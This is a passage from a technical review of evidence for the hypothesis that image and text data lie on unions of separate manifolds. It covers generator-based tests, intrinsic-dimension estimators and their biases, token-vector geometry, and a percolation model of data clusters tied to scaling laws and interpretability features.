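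Connected data can require just as steep a generator. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) studied an equal mixture of two bell curves, each with standard deviation 1, whose centers are a distance D apart. The support of this mixture is the whole space, so it is connected. They showed that a generator producing this mixture must stretch distances somewhere by a factor of at least e^(D²/8), which is about 7 when D is 4 and about 3,000 when D is 8. They conclude that the less probability there is between the peaks, the steeper the generator has to be, whether or not the support is connected. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same observation about newer generators that produce a sample in one step. The class experiment is therefore at best evidence of low density between classes, which is Bengio and colleagues'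 weaker "natural clustering" assumption.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because splitting the data also makes each generator's task simpler. A network that draws only trucks has less to learn than one that draws trucks, frogs and airplanes. The random groups do not control for this, since each is as varied as the whole dataset. Bao and colleagues proved that if each part of the data is easier to fit than the whole, a model given the label of the part it is drawing will do better overall, and their proof does not assume gaps between the parts.

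They also tested this on datasets with only one kind of picture. They sorted the images into clusters, using features from a network trained without labels, and gave the cluster number to a diffusion model as an extra input. With ten clusters, the FID on celebrity portraits improved from 2.14 to 1.91. With a hundred clusters, the FID on bedroom photographs improved from 2.69 to 2.25. If these gains were taken to show that portraits and bedrooms also fall into disconnected pieces, almost any successful split would count as evidence of disconnection. *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models* (2023) mentions that labels also give the model more data to learn from. That can't be the whole reason they help, because labels computed from the images themselves help too.

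Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025), in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, provide a counterexample. Their data come from a grid of bell curves in the plane, so the support is connected. A diffusion model fitted these data worse as they added more bell curves. When they gave the model a label for the bell curve each point came from, the fit stayed good, and labels guessed automatically worked nearly as well as the true ones. The reasoning used in the class experiment would wrongly imply that these data are disconnected.

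The same paper shows that dividing images more finely than by class can improve results further. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, a standard diffusion model that receives class labels scores 9.62. Lavoie and colleagues replaced the labels with codes of 512 symbols, which a network computes from each image, and trained a second model to generate new codes. The score improved to 2.00. Both figures exclude guidance, a common technique for improving samples. Because the codes divide the images far more finely than the classes do, the size of this improvement suggests that the benefit does not come only from separating disconnected classes.

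Splitting by class also sets the class proportions directly: a system that picks the class first produces the right share of 7s automatically, while a single generator has to learn that share. According to *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), diffusion models and related generators can learn the shape of each peak well but get the peaks' relative weights wrong, both when the support is disconnected and when it is only "weakly connected".

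A better experiment would also split data known to be connected into compact groups of the same sizes as the classes, as a control. If splitting by class improved the score much more than splitting the control data did, task simplicity would be a less likely explanation for the improvement. The published comparison lacks such a control.

### What a sample can establish

Without further assumptions, no test based on a finite sample can prove that a distribution's support is disconnected. Moving one millionth of a disconnected distribution's probability onto thin bridges between the pieces connects the support. A sample of 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, has a 94% chance of containing nothing from the bridges, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample of the original distribution. Conversely, cutting a very narrow slit through a connected support disconnects it but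 changes hardly any samples. If none of the 60,000 images falls in a region chosen in advance, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 20,000 images from the distribution fall there.

Kinger, Dyballa and Zucker (2026), in *Bracketing Uncertainty in Clustering Under the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out what one can establish from a sample under stated assumptions. They define a cluster as a connected component and compare two distances. The offset is the shortest distance between two clusters. The fill distance is the farthest that any point of a cluster lies from the nearest sampled point in that cluster, which measures the largest hole in the sample. Their method links two sampled points if each is among the other's k nearest neighbors, where k grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

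They proved that if the offset divided by the fill distance is above a certain threshold, then with high probability no link joins the two pieces, and the graph shows them as separate. Below a lower threshold, some link very probably joins them. In the zone between the thresholds, the theorem guarantees neither outcome, and Kinger and colleagues regard the number of pieces as impossible to identify from the data. Their method therefore builds the graph for a series of values of k around this zone, counts the sufficiently large components each time, and reports the lowest and highest counts.

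More data helps, but slowly in high dimensions. The fill distance shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) for n samples on a d-dimensional piece, so halving it takes about 2^d times as many examples, or about 4,000 times as many when d = 12.

The theorem also assumes that every small ball around a point of a piece contains at least a fixed multiple of r^d of the probability, where r is the ball's radius. This rules out thin bridges containing little data, or allows them only with a multiple so small that the guarantee becomes useless. In one of the paper's examples, the data form two interlocking crescents blurred by Gaussian noise, so the support is the whole plane, which is connected. The method reports between 1 and 6 pieces from 200 points, and 2 from 5,000 points. Two is the useful answer, but it counts the regions where the data are dense rather than the connected pieces of the support.

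On real data, the ranges are often wide or miss the number of classes. Kinger and colleagues got 14 to 19 pieces for photographs of 15 dog breeds, a good match, but 16 to 60 for about 5,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Across the nine labeled real datasets in their main comparison, the range contained the number of classes only twice. A class need not be a separate piece, so a mismatch does not show that the method failed, but these results also cannot confirm that each class is a separate piece. Kinger and colleagues conclude that most of the real datasets they tested lie in the uncertain zone. Their results also depend on the distance measure, so a different representation of the same images could give a different answer.

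### Diffusion models and text

Later work has mostly cited or assumed the 2022 result instead of testing it again. Schulte and Rügamer present it as evidence that many common image datasets lie on a union of manifolds. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes such a union and assumes that a model's faulty images lie outside it. A method that reduces these faults is useful whether or not the pieces are separate, so its success would not show that they are.

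Diffusion models could in principle provide a better test than autoencoders. Salmona and colleagues found that they can produce well-separated peaks without a very steep network, because they separate the peaks gradually over many small steps. Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* that the samples converge to the data's support even when the network makes sizable errors, as long as the errors stay proportional to the correct "score", the vector that guides each step of noise removal. A researcher might therefore generate a huge number of digits and look for ones between a 4 and a 9.

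However, such digits would be weak evidence of a bridge. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes diffusion models trained on a few narrow, well-separated bell curves on a line. Among 100 million generated points, some lay between neighboring peaks, where the training distribution has practically no probability, though far fewer lay between distant peaks than between close ones. These points probably appear because the correct score reverses direction abruptly halfway between two peaks, and a network that smooths out this reversal violates the assumption of proportional errors. An in-between digit could therefore come from the model's errors, and a lack of such digits could mean only that the training set had none.

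Results from classifiers are similarly ambiguous. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) describes an algorithm that changes an image only in directions that affect a classifier's output. The algorithm found continuous paths between different MNIST test images, but none from a noisy image to a clean one. These paths suggest a single connected surface, but that surface also contains images that are neither digits nor transitions between digits. The paths therefore show how the classifier organizes the input space, and they need not pass through anything a person would write.

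Any distribution over texts trivially has disconnected support, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length and each one is an isolated point. The same is true of digital images, but neighboring brightness levels are so close together that a continuous model is a reasonable idealization. A meaningful test for text is whether texts form groups with gaps much wider than the usual spacing, which requires a way to measure distance between texts. Kinger and colleagues included text datasets in their comparison and found no clear separation in the representations they used. Brown and colleagues tested only images. Work on language models' token vectors, including Robinson and colleagues' tests and *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), examines whether the vectors lie on a manifold or a stratified space, not whether there are gaps between them.

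## How many dimensions each piece has

In the formula for a union of manifolds, each piece has its own dimension d(ℓ). Checking this requires estimating dimension from a finite sample, and the common methods measure different properties.

### Ratios of distances

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension come from the distances between a data point and its nearest neighbors. Suppose the data around a point evenly fill a flat d-dimensional patch, and the second-nearest neighbor is at distance T₂. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so the chance that it lies within distance uT₂, for u between 0 and 1, is u^d. On a curve, where d = 1, the chance that the nearest neighbor is less than half as far away as the second is one in two. In 20 dimensions the chance is about one in a million, and the two neighbors are usually at almost the same distance.

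TwoNN estimates the dimension d by averaging the logarithm of T₂/T₁ over all data points and taking the reciprocal, because the logarithm has an average of 1/d. If the mean is 0.05, the estimate is 1/0.05 = 20, and the second neighbor is typically about 5% farther away than the first. Local density cancels out of the ratio because it scales both distances by the same factor.

The older Levina–Bickel estimator uses k neighbors instead of two. It averages the logarithm of T_k/T_j over the k − 1 nearer neighbors, where T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbor, and again takes the reciprocal. If a point's four nearest neighbors are at distances 1.00, 1.04, 1.07 and 1.10, the three logarithms are 0.095, 0.056 and 0.028. Their mean is 0.060, so the estimate is about 17. A larger k reduces the random error, but it also covers a larger region, where the data may curve or become sparser.

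For a whole dataset, researchers usually average these means over all points before taking the reciprocal, which gives low-dimensional points more influence. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an image generator that draws golden retrievers from 120 random numbers. The estimate for 64,000 pictures was 22 when all the numbers varied and 3 when only one did. For the two sets combined, the estimate was 5, far below the average of 12.5.

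### Spread of variance

The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance of the data. It uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the data's perpendicular principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_n²)

For eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10²/34, or about 2.9. If m directions had equal variance and the rest had none, it would be exactly m.

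The participation ratio can be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. The circle from the coin-tossing example varies equally along x and y, so its participation ratio is 2, even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. A long, thin solid block with variances of 100, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 3 but a participation ratio of 1.04.

Local principal component analysis avoids part of this problem by computing the eigenvalues separately in each small neighborhood, where a manifold is nearly flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe a common rule that counts the eigenvalues above 5% of the largest. For eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the rule gives 4 dimensions. The threshold is arbitrary, but they found it often outperformed most alternatives.

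### How far off the estimates can be

Schulte and Rügamer tested the TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimators on samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. The number of axes in the surrounding space made little difference.

Points in high-dimensional data have no close neighbors. If 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, the expected number within distance r of the center is 5,000 × r^50, which does not reach one until r is about 0.84. Even the central point's nearest neighbor is therefore most of the way to the edge, and the neighborhoods of other points extend outside the ball. Curvature adds to the problem. According to Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, fully describing how a d-dimensional manifold bends at one point of a p-dimensional space takes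 d(p − d) numbers. For a 20-dimensional piece in CIFAR-10's input space, that is 61,040 numbers, far too many to estimate from a few dozen neighbors.

Estimates can also be too high. The retriever pictures controlled by a single number lie on a curve, which has one dimension, but their estimated dimension was 3. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on MNIST that draws digits from 16 random numbers, so its output has at most 16 dimensions. Two estimators based on diffusion models gave 106 and 170 for that output. Published estimates for MNIST itself range from 10 to over 100. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than absolute values, provided the method and sample size stay the same.

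### Differences between classes

Brown and colleagues compared classes by applying the Levina–Bickel estimator separately to each class in six datasets, the five from their disconnectedness experiment and ImageNet. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, whichever k they used. To rule out chance, they drew 11 random subsamples from each class, usually of 1,000 images. Estimates differed much more between classes than between subsamples of one class, again except on SVHN. SVHN may be an exception because its photographs of house numbers vary mainly in lighting, color and typeface, whatever the digit.

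Subsampling reveals random error but not bias. The known bias probably did not create the differences between classes, because it is largest for high-dimensional data and so makes classes look more alike. But classes may also differ in how sharply they bend or how unevenly the images fill them, and both can change the estimates. The result is good evidence that some classes are more complex than others and weaker evidence that their dimensions differ in the strict sense, but it is no evidence that the classes are separate.

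Brown and colleagues also tested whether the differences matter in practice. They trained one generator per class and set the length of each generator's internal code to the estimated dimension of its class. This changed little compared with using one length for all classes, as the FID improved from 76.9 to 74.5 on MNIST but worsened from 87.7 to 92.4 on SVHN. On the mixed retriever pictures, matching the code lengths to the estimates of 22 and 3 helped a lot, but the benefit shrank when they made the true dimensions more similar. They conclude that the differences between real classes are too small to affect these generators much.

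Classes with higher estimated dimension also tend to be harder to classify. Brown and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and found correlations of −0.24 to −0.27 between a class's estimated dimension and the network's accuracy on it. Dimension accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy. It may not cause the lower accuracy, since cluttered backgrounds could both raise the estimate and make images harder to classify.

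They then gave high-dimensional classes more weight in training, and accuracy rose from 61.38% to 61.77%. They call this improvement significant because the error bars (0.17 and 0.20 points) do not overlap. If these are standard errors, as in their other tables, the gain is about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily have happened by chance.

### Differences within a class

A class estimate is an average over many points, and Wang and Wang examined the spread around that average. For each point x, let m(x) be the mean logarithm that the Levina–Bickel method computes from k neighbors, before it takes the reciprocal. Even on a perfect manifold, m(x) varies by chance, but the amount is predictable. One can write m(x) as a sum of k − 1 independent terms, one for each step from a neighbor to the next, and each term has mean 1/((k − 1)d) and variance 1/((k − 1)²d²). The sum therefore has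 mean 1/d and variance 1/((k − 1)d²). Wang and Wang's indicator compares the actual variance with this prediction:

I_k = (k − 1) × (variance of m) / (mean of m)²

I_k should be about 1 on a manifold of any dimension. If half the points had dimension 10 and half dimension 20, I_k would be about 12 for k = 100.

Wang and Wang computed the indicator for individual classes from the same six datasets. At k = 100, every class they tested scored significantly above 1, while random points on ellipsoids, in samples of the same size, scored about 1. Their set of pictures of a rectangle and a disk, which narrows to a curve where one shape hides the other, scored 17.25. About 27% of those pictures had a local dimension estimate below 1.5. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2023) uses a different score, based on how far a point's surroundings differ from flat space, and also reports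 points in image data that do not fit a manifold.

To find out what raises the indicator, Wang and Wang made pictures in which a handwritten 2 slides along the top half and a 4 along the bottom half. They then introduced one complication at a time:

| Complication | I₁₀ | I₂₀ | I₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| A square can hide the 4 | 2.33 | 4.57 | 21.2 |
| A narrow rectangle can hide part of the 4 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 5.26 |
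| The 2 can slide out of the frame | 1.94 | 2.97 | 5.59 |
| Half the pictures contain an extra line | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| The lighting varies | 1.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| The picture shrinks by a random factor | 1.57 | 2.11 | 3.44 |

The narrow rectangle never covers the whole 4, so the position of the 4 always affects the image and the dimension never strictly drops, but the indicator reaches 5.26. A high value therefore shows that the data look uneven at the scale of k neighbors, which can happen when a direction of change becomes faint without disappearing. That scale can be rather large, since 100 neighbors are a fifth of a CIFAR-100 class, but real classes also scored above 1 with k = 20.

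A more serious problem is that a class may not be a single connected piece. If jets and biplanes formed two separate pieces with different dimensions, the class "airplane" would score above 1 even if each piece were a perfect manifold. This objection doesn't apply to the rectangle-and-disk pictures, because each picture depends continuously on two numbers, which makes the whole set connected. These pictures show that simple overlap between objects can produce a connected set of mixed dimension, but they don't show how common such sets are among photographs.

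Brown and colleagues' formula fails when dimension varies within a connected piece, because a connected manifold has a single dimension. Splitting the piece into a one-dimensional part and a two-dimensional part doesn't help, since the parts touch and the formula requires their closures to share no points. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not cover this variation. The CW complex hypothesis does, but an estimate of 12 for a whole class may then be the correct dimension for few of its images.

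Wang and Wang suspect that mixed dimension is one reason diffusion models draw hands badly, since hands add many directions of change to pictures that otherwise have fewer. They tested the idea on pictures of four digits, where only the 8 varied in half the pictures and all four digits varied in the other half. A diffusion model trained on both kinds produced the simpler kind 56% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is in the direction they predicted, but it is small and comes from artificial data.

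### Counting active dimensions

Lu and colleagues use VAEase, a modified variational autoencoder, to count dimensions separately for each input. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to each number in an image's code before decoding it. Training keeps the noise small in the numbers the decoder uses, called the "active dimensions", and makes it large enough in the rest to hide their values. An ordinary decoder can avoid the noise in a number only by ignoring that number for every input, so all inputs tend to share the same active dimensions. VAEase multiplies each number by one minus its noise level before decoding. A number that is pure noise has a noise level of 1, so the decoder receives zero for that input and can still use the number for other inputs.

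They proved that if the data lie on a union of manifolds, the best possible VAEase uses, for almost every input, as many active dimensions as that input's manifold has. The result holds in the limit of vanishing reconstruction error, and the code must be at least as long as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. On four curved manifolds of dimension 5, 5, 10 and 10, the trained VAEase came close, giving 5, 5, 11 and 11. An ordinary variational autoencoder gave 17 to 21, and a sparse autoencoder with the usual penalty gave 20 to 39. For the generator with 16 random inputs, VAEase gave 14.9.

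Real test images averaged 16.2 active dimensions for MNIST and 12.4 for Fashion-MNIST. Lu and colleagues report that the active dimensions correlate with the labels in both datasets. This fits the idea that each class has its own directions of change, but it does not show that the classes are separate, because the theorem also holds for overlapping manifolds. The counts also depend on how much reconstruction error one accepts, since finer detail takes more dimensions to encode.

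### Token vectors and scale

For language models, the estimated dimension depends heavily on the range of distances used to measure it. Robinson and colleagues estimated the dimension around every token vector in four models. In Mistral 7B, the median was 48 at small distances and 6 at larger ones. Llemma 7B has the same vocabulary, but its median was 4,096 at small distances, which is the full number of axes, and 11 at larger ones. The geometry evidently depends on how a model was trained as well as on the language.

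A structure can be orderly even if its dimension drops with distance. Cardboard, for example, is three-dimensional up close but looks two-dimensional at distances much greater than its thickness. Robinson and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of test. The stricter kind rejects a token if the dimension changes at all with distance, while the looser kind rejects it only if the dimension increases.

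The strict test rejected 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of Pythia's 50,254, 40 of Mistral's 32,016, and 33 of Llemma's 32,016. The looser test rejected some tokens in GPT-2, very few in Mistral and Llemma, and none in Pythia. The strict test's rejections, about one token in a thousand, are enough to rule out a gently curved manifold, which has to look flat around every point. But the tests can't show that the remaining tokens do lie on such a manifold.

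Schulte and Rügamer point out that the exact dimension of any set of token vectors is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so a small enough ball around one vector contains no others, and shrinking the ball further does not reduce the probability inside it. The dimension is also zero at every later layer, because there are only countably many finite prompts. A dimension estimate for a language model can therefore only describe how the vectors are spaced over some range of distances. They treat images as continuous and do not extend this argument to them.

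### Estimates that rise when the dimension cannot

Schulte and Rügamer's main objection also applies to image networks. It concerns Lipschitz layers, which enlarge distances by at most a fixed factor L. Suppose the data have dimension d around a point x, so a small ball of radius r around x contains a probability proportional to r^d. Every input within r/L of x lands within r of the output f(x), so the ball of radius r around f(x) contains at least the probability of the input ball of radius r/L. Because L is fixed, that probability is also proportional to r^d. If the output had a dimension above d, its small balls would contain less probability than this, which is impossible. The pointwise dimension can therefore fall from one layer to the next but cannot rise. In a union of manifolds, the argument applies to each piece separately.

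Weighted sums, ReLU, softmax, pooling and the usual normalization steps are all Lipschitz. Standard attention, which combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only on bounded sets. It multiplies its inputs by one another, so its sensitivity has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem still covers image networks with attention. Schulte and Rügamer also set aside operations whose output can jump, such as keeping only the few highest scores. These are unlikely to make a difference, because a function made of finitely many Lipschitz parts can't raise the dimension either.

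In several standard image classifiers, however, TwoNN estimates increase over the early layers and fall again later. Schulte and Rügamer found increases even when they estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet classes, so mixing classes of different dimensions does not explain the rise. They also gave three language models 10,000 Wikipedia passages each, and the estimated dimension of the activations at the last token again rose in the early layers. Since the true dimension can only stay level or fall, a constant underestimate would give estimates that do the same. The error must therefore change from layer to layer, and a rising estimate is not evidence that the dimension rises.

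The immediate cause is that the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts in the early layers of the language models, which brings their ratios closer to 1. If the first two neighbors are at distances 10 and 11, the logarithm of the ratio gives an estimated dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20, whereas doubling both would not change it.

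Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of this change. In the language models, it can't be the number of neurons, which is 4,096 in every layer, and the angles between activations hardly change either. The activations get longer in these models but tend to get shorter in the older image networks, so length doesn't explain the change in both.

The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues matches the dimension estimates better. Like the participation ratio, it measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. It equals minus the sum of p log p, where p is each eigenvalue's share of the total. For eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the entropy is 1.19. Its exponential, 3.3, can be read as a number of directions, much like the participation ratio of 2.9. In both language and image models, entropy rises and falls across the layers in nearly the same way as the dimension estimates. From this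 similarity, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The thin block suggests how the two could be connected. In a sparse sample, neighboring points are farther apart along the block than the block is thick, so the data look like a line and the nearest-neighbor estimate is close to 1. If a layer shrinks the long direction tenfold, all three variances become equal. The participation ratio then rises from 1.04 to 3, and the nearest-neighbor estimate also rises towards 3, although the block is three-dimensional both before and after the layer.

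The theorem compares layers, so it does not directly refute estimates made on raw pixels. Schulte and Rügamer themselves cite the differences Brown and colleagues found between classes as evidence for a union of manifolds. But pixel estimates come from the same methods and are open to the same errors. Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. If they are lower bounds at every layer, the pixel estimate would be too low whenever a later layer has a higher one, because no layer can have a higher dimension than its input. Differences between classes on raw pixels can still indicate which classes vary in more ways, but an estimate of 20 for a class of photographs is not a reliable count of the independent directions in which they vary.

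## A model of why data would form clusters

Unlike the generator experiments and dimension estimates, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) offers an explanation of why data would come in separate pieces. It uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies clusters of randomly filled sites on a grid. In Brill's model, a single number determines whether the data form many separate clusters or one dominant cluster.

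### Inputs that share a rule

The model starts from a lattice of possible inputs with d axes. Each axis is one way inputs can vary, not counting symmetries such as shifting a photograph, which leaves the scene the same. Each axis has a finite number of distinguishable values, so the lattice consists of separate points, or "sites". A site has 2d neighbors, one step up and one step down along each axis.

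Brill assumes that a realistic task combines many behaviors. A language model, for example, may have to write Python code, compose a sonnet or choose a chess move. Each input x therefore has its own rule f_x, and the correct output for x is f_x(x). Two neighboring inputs have a "bond" if each one's rule also gives the right output for the other. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4. If the rule for each is "double it", both rules give 6 and 8, so there is a bond. If the rule for 3 is "double it" but the rule for 4 is "square it", the rule for 4 gives 9 for the input 3 instead of 6, so there is no bond.

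Chains of bonds join inputs into clusters. A learner that has worked out the rule from some members of a cluster can apply it to the rest. An input without bonds is "out of distribution", because a learner can only memorize its output.

Brill also assumes that the input format is unrelated to the structure of the task, and therefore treats the pattern of bonds as random. In a simpler, equivalent version of the model, each site is occupied independently with probability p, and neighboring occupied sites belong to the same cluster.

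### The threshold

A path that arrives at a site can continue to any of 2d − 1 further neighbors, of which (2d − 1)p are occupied on average. In a high-dimensional lattice, a random path rarely runs into itself, so one can treat a cluster as a tree without loops. The tree can grow forever if (2d − 1)p is above 1, and eventually stops growing if it is below 1. The threshold is therefore p_c = 1/(2d − 1), which is 1/199, or about 0.5%, for 100 axes.

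Small changes in p have large effects near the threshold. At 90% of the threshold, an occupied site has on average 0.35 members of its cluster exactly ten steps away, compared with 2.6 at 110%. The cluster around an occupied site averages about 10 sites at 90% of the threshold and about 100 at 99%.

Below the threshold, all clusters are finite and separate, as in the multi-manifold hypothesis. Above it, there is also an "infinite" cluster that spans the whole lattice, which Brill identifies with the single data manifold. The two hypotheses therefore describe two ranges of p in one model, with a gradual change between them. With many axes, the infinite cluster's share u of the occupied sites satisfies u = 1 − e^(−u·p/p_c), so it is 18% at 1.1 times the threshold and reaches half at about 1.4 times. Over this range, the data consist of one large piece and many small ones.

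The model has no mechanism that drives p towards the threshold, but Brill suggests that people select datasets that are feasible to learn. Far below the threshold, almost every input has its own rule, so there is little to generalize. Far above it, the infinite cluster has the full dimension d, and learning a function on it takes an enormous number of examples. Learning is useful and efficient only near the threshold, where the clusters are large but low-dimensional.

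### Cluster sizes and dimension

At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2) for large s, in any lattice with at least six dimensions. Clusters of size 100 are therefore about 0.3% (10^(−5/2)) as common as clusters of size 10. Each contains ten times as many points, so together they hold about 3% as many points. Large clusters still hold a substantial share of all points because there are many possible large sizes. The share in clusters of size s or more is roughly 1/√s, so about a tenth of all points lie in clusters of at least 100 points.

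The exponent comes from calculating the average cluster size in two ways. The first adds up the expected number of cluster members at every distance from a site, which gives an average that grows like 1/(p_c − p) as p approaches the threshold from below. The second assumes that cluster counts fall like s^(−τ), with an exponential cutoff at a size proportional to 1/(p_c − p)². This makes the average proportional to (p_c − p)^(−2(3 − τ)). The two results agree only if 2(3 − τ) = 1, so τ = 5/2.

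Clusters at the threshold also have a fractal dimension of 4, so the number of points in a cluster grows as the fourth power of its width. A path of l steps through a high-dimensional lattice behaves like a random walk, so its ends are typically about √l apart. Crossing a cluster of s points along its branches takes about √s steps, so its width in space is about s^(1/4). A cluster twice as wide has 16 times as many points. The clusters are also self-similar, meaning that a part of a large cluster has the same statistical structure as a whole smaller one.

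### From cluster sizes to scaling laws

Neural networks follow scaling laws, in which the error on new data falls as a power of the network's size or of the number of training examples. The cluster sizes in Brill's model imply such laws. The kth-largest cluster's size is proportional to 1/k², so the tenth-largest is a hundredth the size of the largest. Learning a cluster's rule removes an amount of error proportional to the cluster's size.

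Suppose first that each cluster takes one unit of a network's capacity. A network with N units learns the N largest clusters, and the remaining error is the sum of 1/k² over all later clusters, or about 1/N. The error falls more slowly with extra data, because most new examples come from clusters already represented in the data. With n examples, the kth cluster receives about n/k², so the data cover roughly the √n largest clusters and the remaining error is about 1/√n.

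In practice a cluster takes many units or examples to learn accurately. The error on a four-dimensional cluster falls with an exponent of c/4, where c is at least 2 for a learner that copies the nearest example and at least 4 for a ReLU network. If fitting the clusters is harder than finding them, this exponent sets the overall rate. For a ReLU network the exponent is at least 1, so the overall data exponent remains 0.5.

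Brill compares this prediction with fits to the Chinchilla language models. The original fit gave a data exponent of 0.28, and a reanalysis gave 0.37. With a hundred times as much data, the predicted exponent of 0.5 would cut the reducible error by a factor of 10, and the fitted ones by factors of about 3.6 and 5.5. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could learn somewhat more efficiently. But if 0.5 is only the best achievable rate, every lower measurement is compatible with the model. The prediction for network size is even less specific. It is either 0.39 or 1, depending on how the number of weights translates into capacity, while the fitted values are about 0.35.

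Brill also tested the laws on simulated clusters, using a nearest-neighbor learner. The error matched the predictions well across 50 random seeds. This supports the derivation but is not evidence about real data, because the simulation assumed percolation clusters. The learner also received the full map of each cluster and the cluster label of every point.

Scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links. Neither the graph nor the walks had any power-law structure, but the error still fell as a power of network size and of the amount of data, with average exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75. For real text, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a competing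 explanation that relates the scaling of test error to two properties of natural language. The existence of scaling laws is therefore weak evidence that data form clusters with power-law sizes.

### Context features and component features

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) uses the same model to predict which features a network would learn. Context features identify the cluster or subcluster that contains an input. Component features are the input's coordinates within that cluster, and the network needs them to compute the output. Brill's examples of context features include neurons in the Pythia language models that respond to French text, Go code or US Patent Office documents. A smaller third group, surface features, exploits quirks of the input format.

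Context features should form a hierarchy, because large clusters contain subclusters, which contain smaller ones. Several can be active at once, just as "code" and "Go code" can both apply to a text. Features of different clusters should never be active together, since each input belongs to only one cluster. This suits sparse autoencoders, which allow few active entries. The component features of a single cluster, however, should all be active together, and Brill expects them to need four-dimensional representations because the clusters are four-dimensional. The circle of weekdays found in some language models does not match that expectation.

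The mix of features depends on p:

| Occupation probability | Structure of the data | Context features | Component features |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or just below the threshold | Many separate clusters | Many | Many |
| Just above the threshold | One large, low-dimensional cluster | Few | Few |
| Far above the threshold | One high-dimensional cluster | None | Many |

The claim in the middle row is the least secure. Brill presumes that a low-dimensional cluster needs few features, but near the threshold the infinite cluster is also self-similar, so it should have many levels of subclusters for context features to identify. Many finite clusters also remain near the threshold.

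Brill's main comparison with real networks concerns feature splitting. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* found that one feature in a small sparse autoencoder often becomes several more specific features in a larger one. This could happen if the true features form a hierarchy, because a small autoencoder may have one feature for a cluster while a larger one has features for its subclusters. If the true features formed a plain list, a larger autoencoder would only add the missing ones.

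*A Is for Absorption* describes a related failure in identifying a token's first letter. A dictionary entry that seems to represent a letter stays inactive on some tokens where it should be active. Brill attributes such failures to special cases getting their own entries in larger dictionaries, which again fits a hierarchy. But feature splitting is weak evidence for percolation in particular. Any hierarchy of concepts could produce these effects, whatever the sizes of its clusters, and a sparse autoencoder can also split a smooth manifold that has no subclusters.

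### A synthetic dataset

A better test needs data whose true features are known. Brill and Carlson generate such data at the threshold in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026). Their program first sets the cluster sizes by adding one point at a time. Each point starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its size. This process gives the required exponent of 5/2.

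The program then builds a tree for each cluster. It arranges the points in a circle in random order, with each point as its own block. At each step it picks a random point, links it to a random point in the next block around the circle, and merges the two blocks. Brill and Carlson proved that this procedure is equally likely to produce any possible tree on those points, which is also the distribution of percolation clusters at the threshold. The order of the merges gives the hierarchy of subclusters. This exact method replaced an approximate one that PIRAMID, the research group developing the dataset, had used.

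The program then places each tree in a 100-dimensional space. It starts with one point, puts each of that point's neighbors a random step away, and continues outward along the branches. Every point and every merged block also gets a random value from a bell curve. The target for a point is the sum of its own value and those of all the blocks that contain it, divided by the square root of the number of values. Suppose A merges with B into a block with value 0.5, and that block merges with C into a larger block with value −1. If A's own value is 0.3, its target is (0.3 + 0.5 − 1)/√3, or about −0.12.

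Brill and Carlson trained one network on a single cluster of 200,000 points and another on a collection of clusters. They generated two million points for the collection but dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 points. Under the model's size distribution, this removes more than 90% of the points, including the long tail of small clusters the model is meant to represent. The networks explained 94% of the variance in the targets for the single cluster and 88% for the collection. Copying the nearest point's target did about as well (94% and 86%), while a weighted sum of the coordinates explained only 51% and 39%.

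The only interpretability method tested was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a known quantity, here the value of a subcluster. Probes on the networks' activations had consistently lower errors than probes on the raw coordinates. The advantage was greatest for small subclusters, perhaps because the large ones are already apparent from the coordinates. The error hardly changed from layer to layer, so there was no sign that the networks work through the hierarchy step by step.

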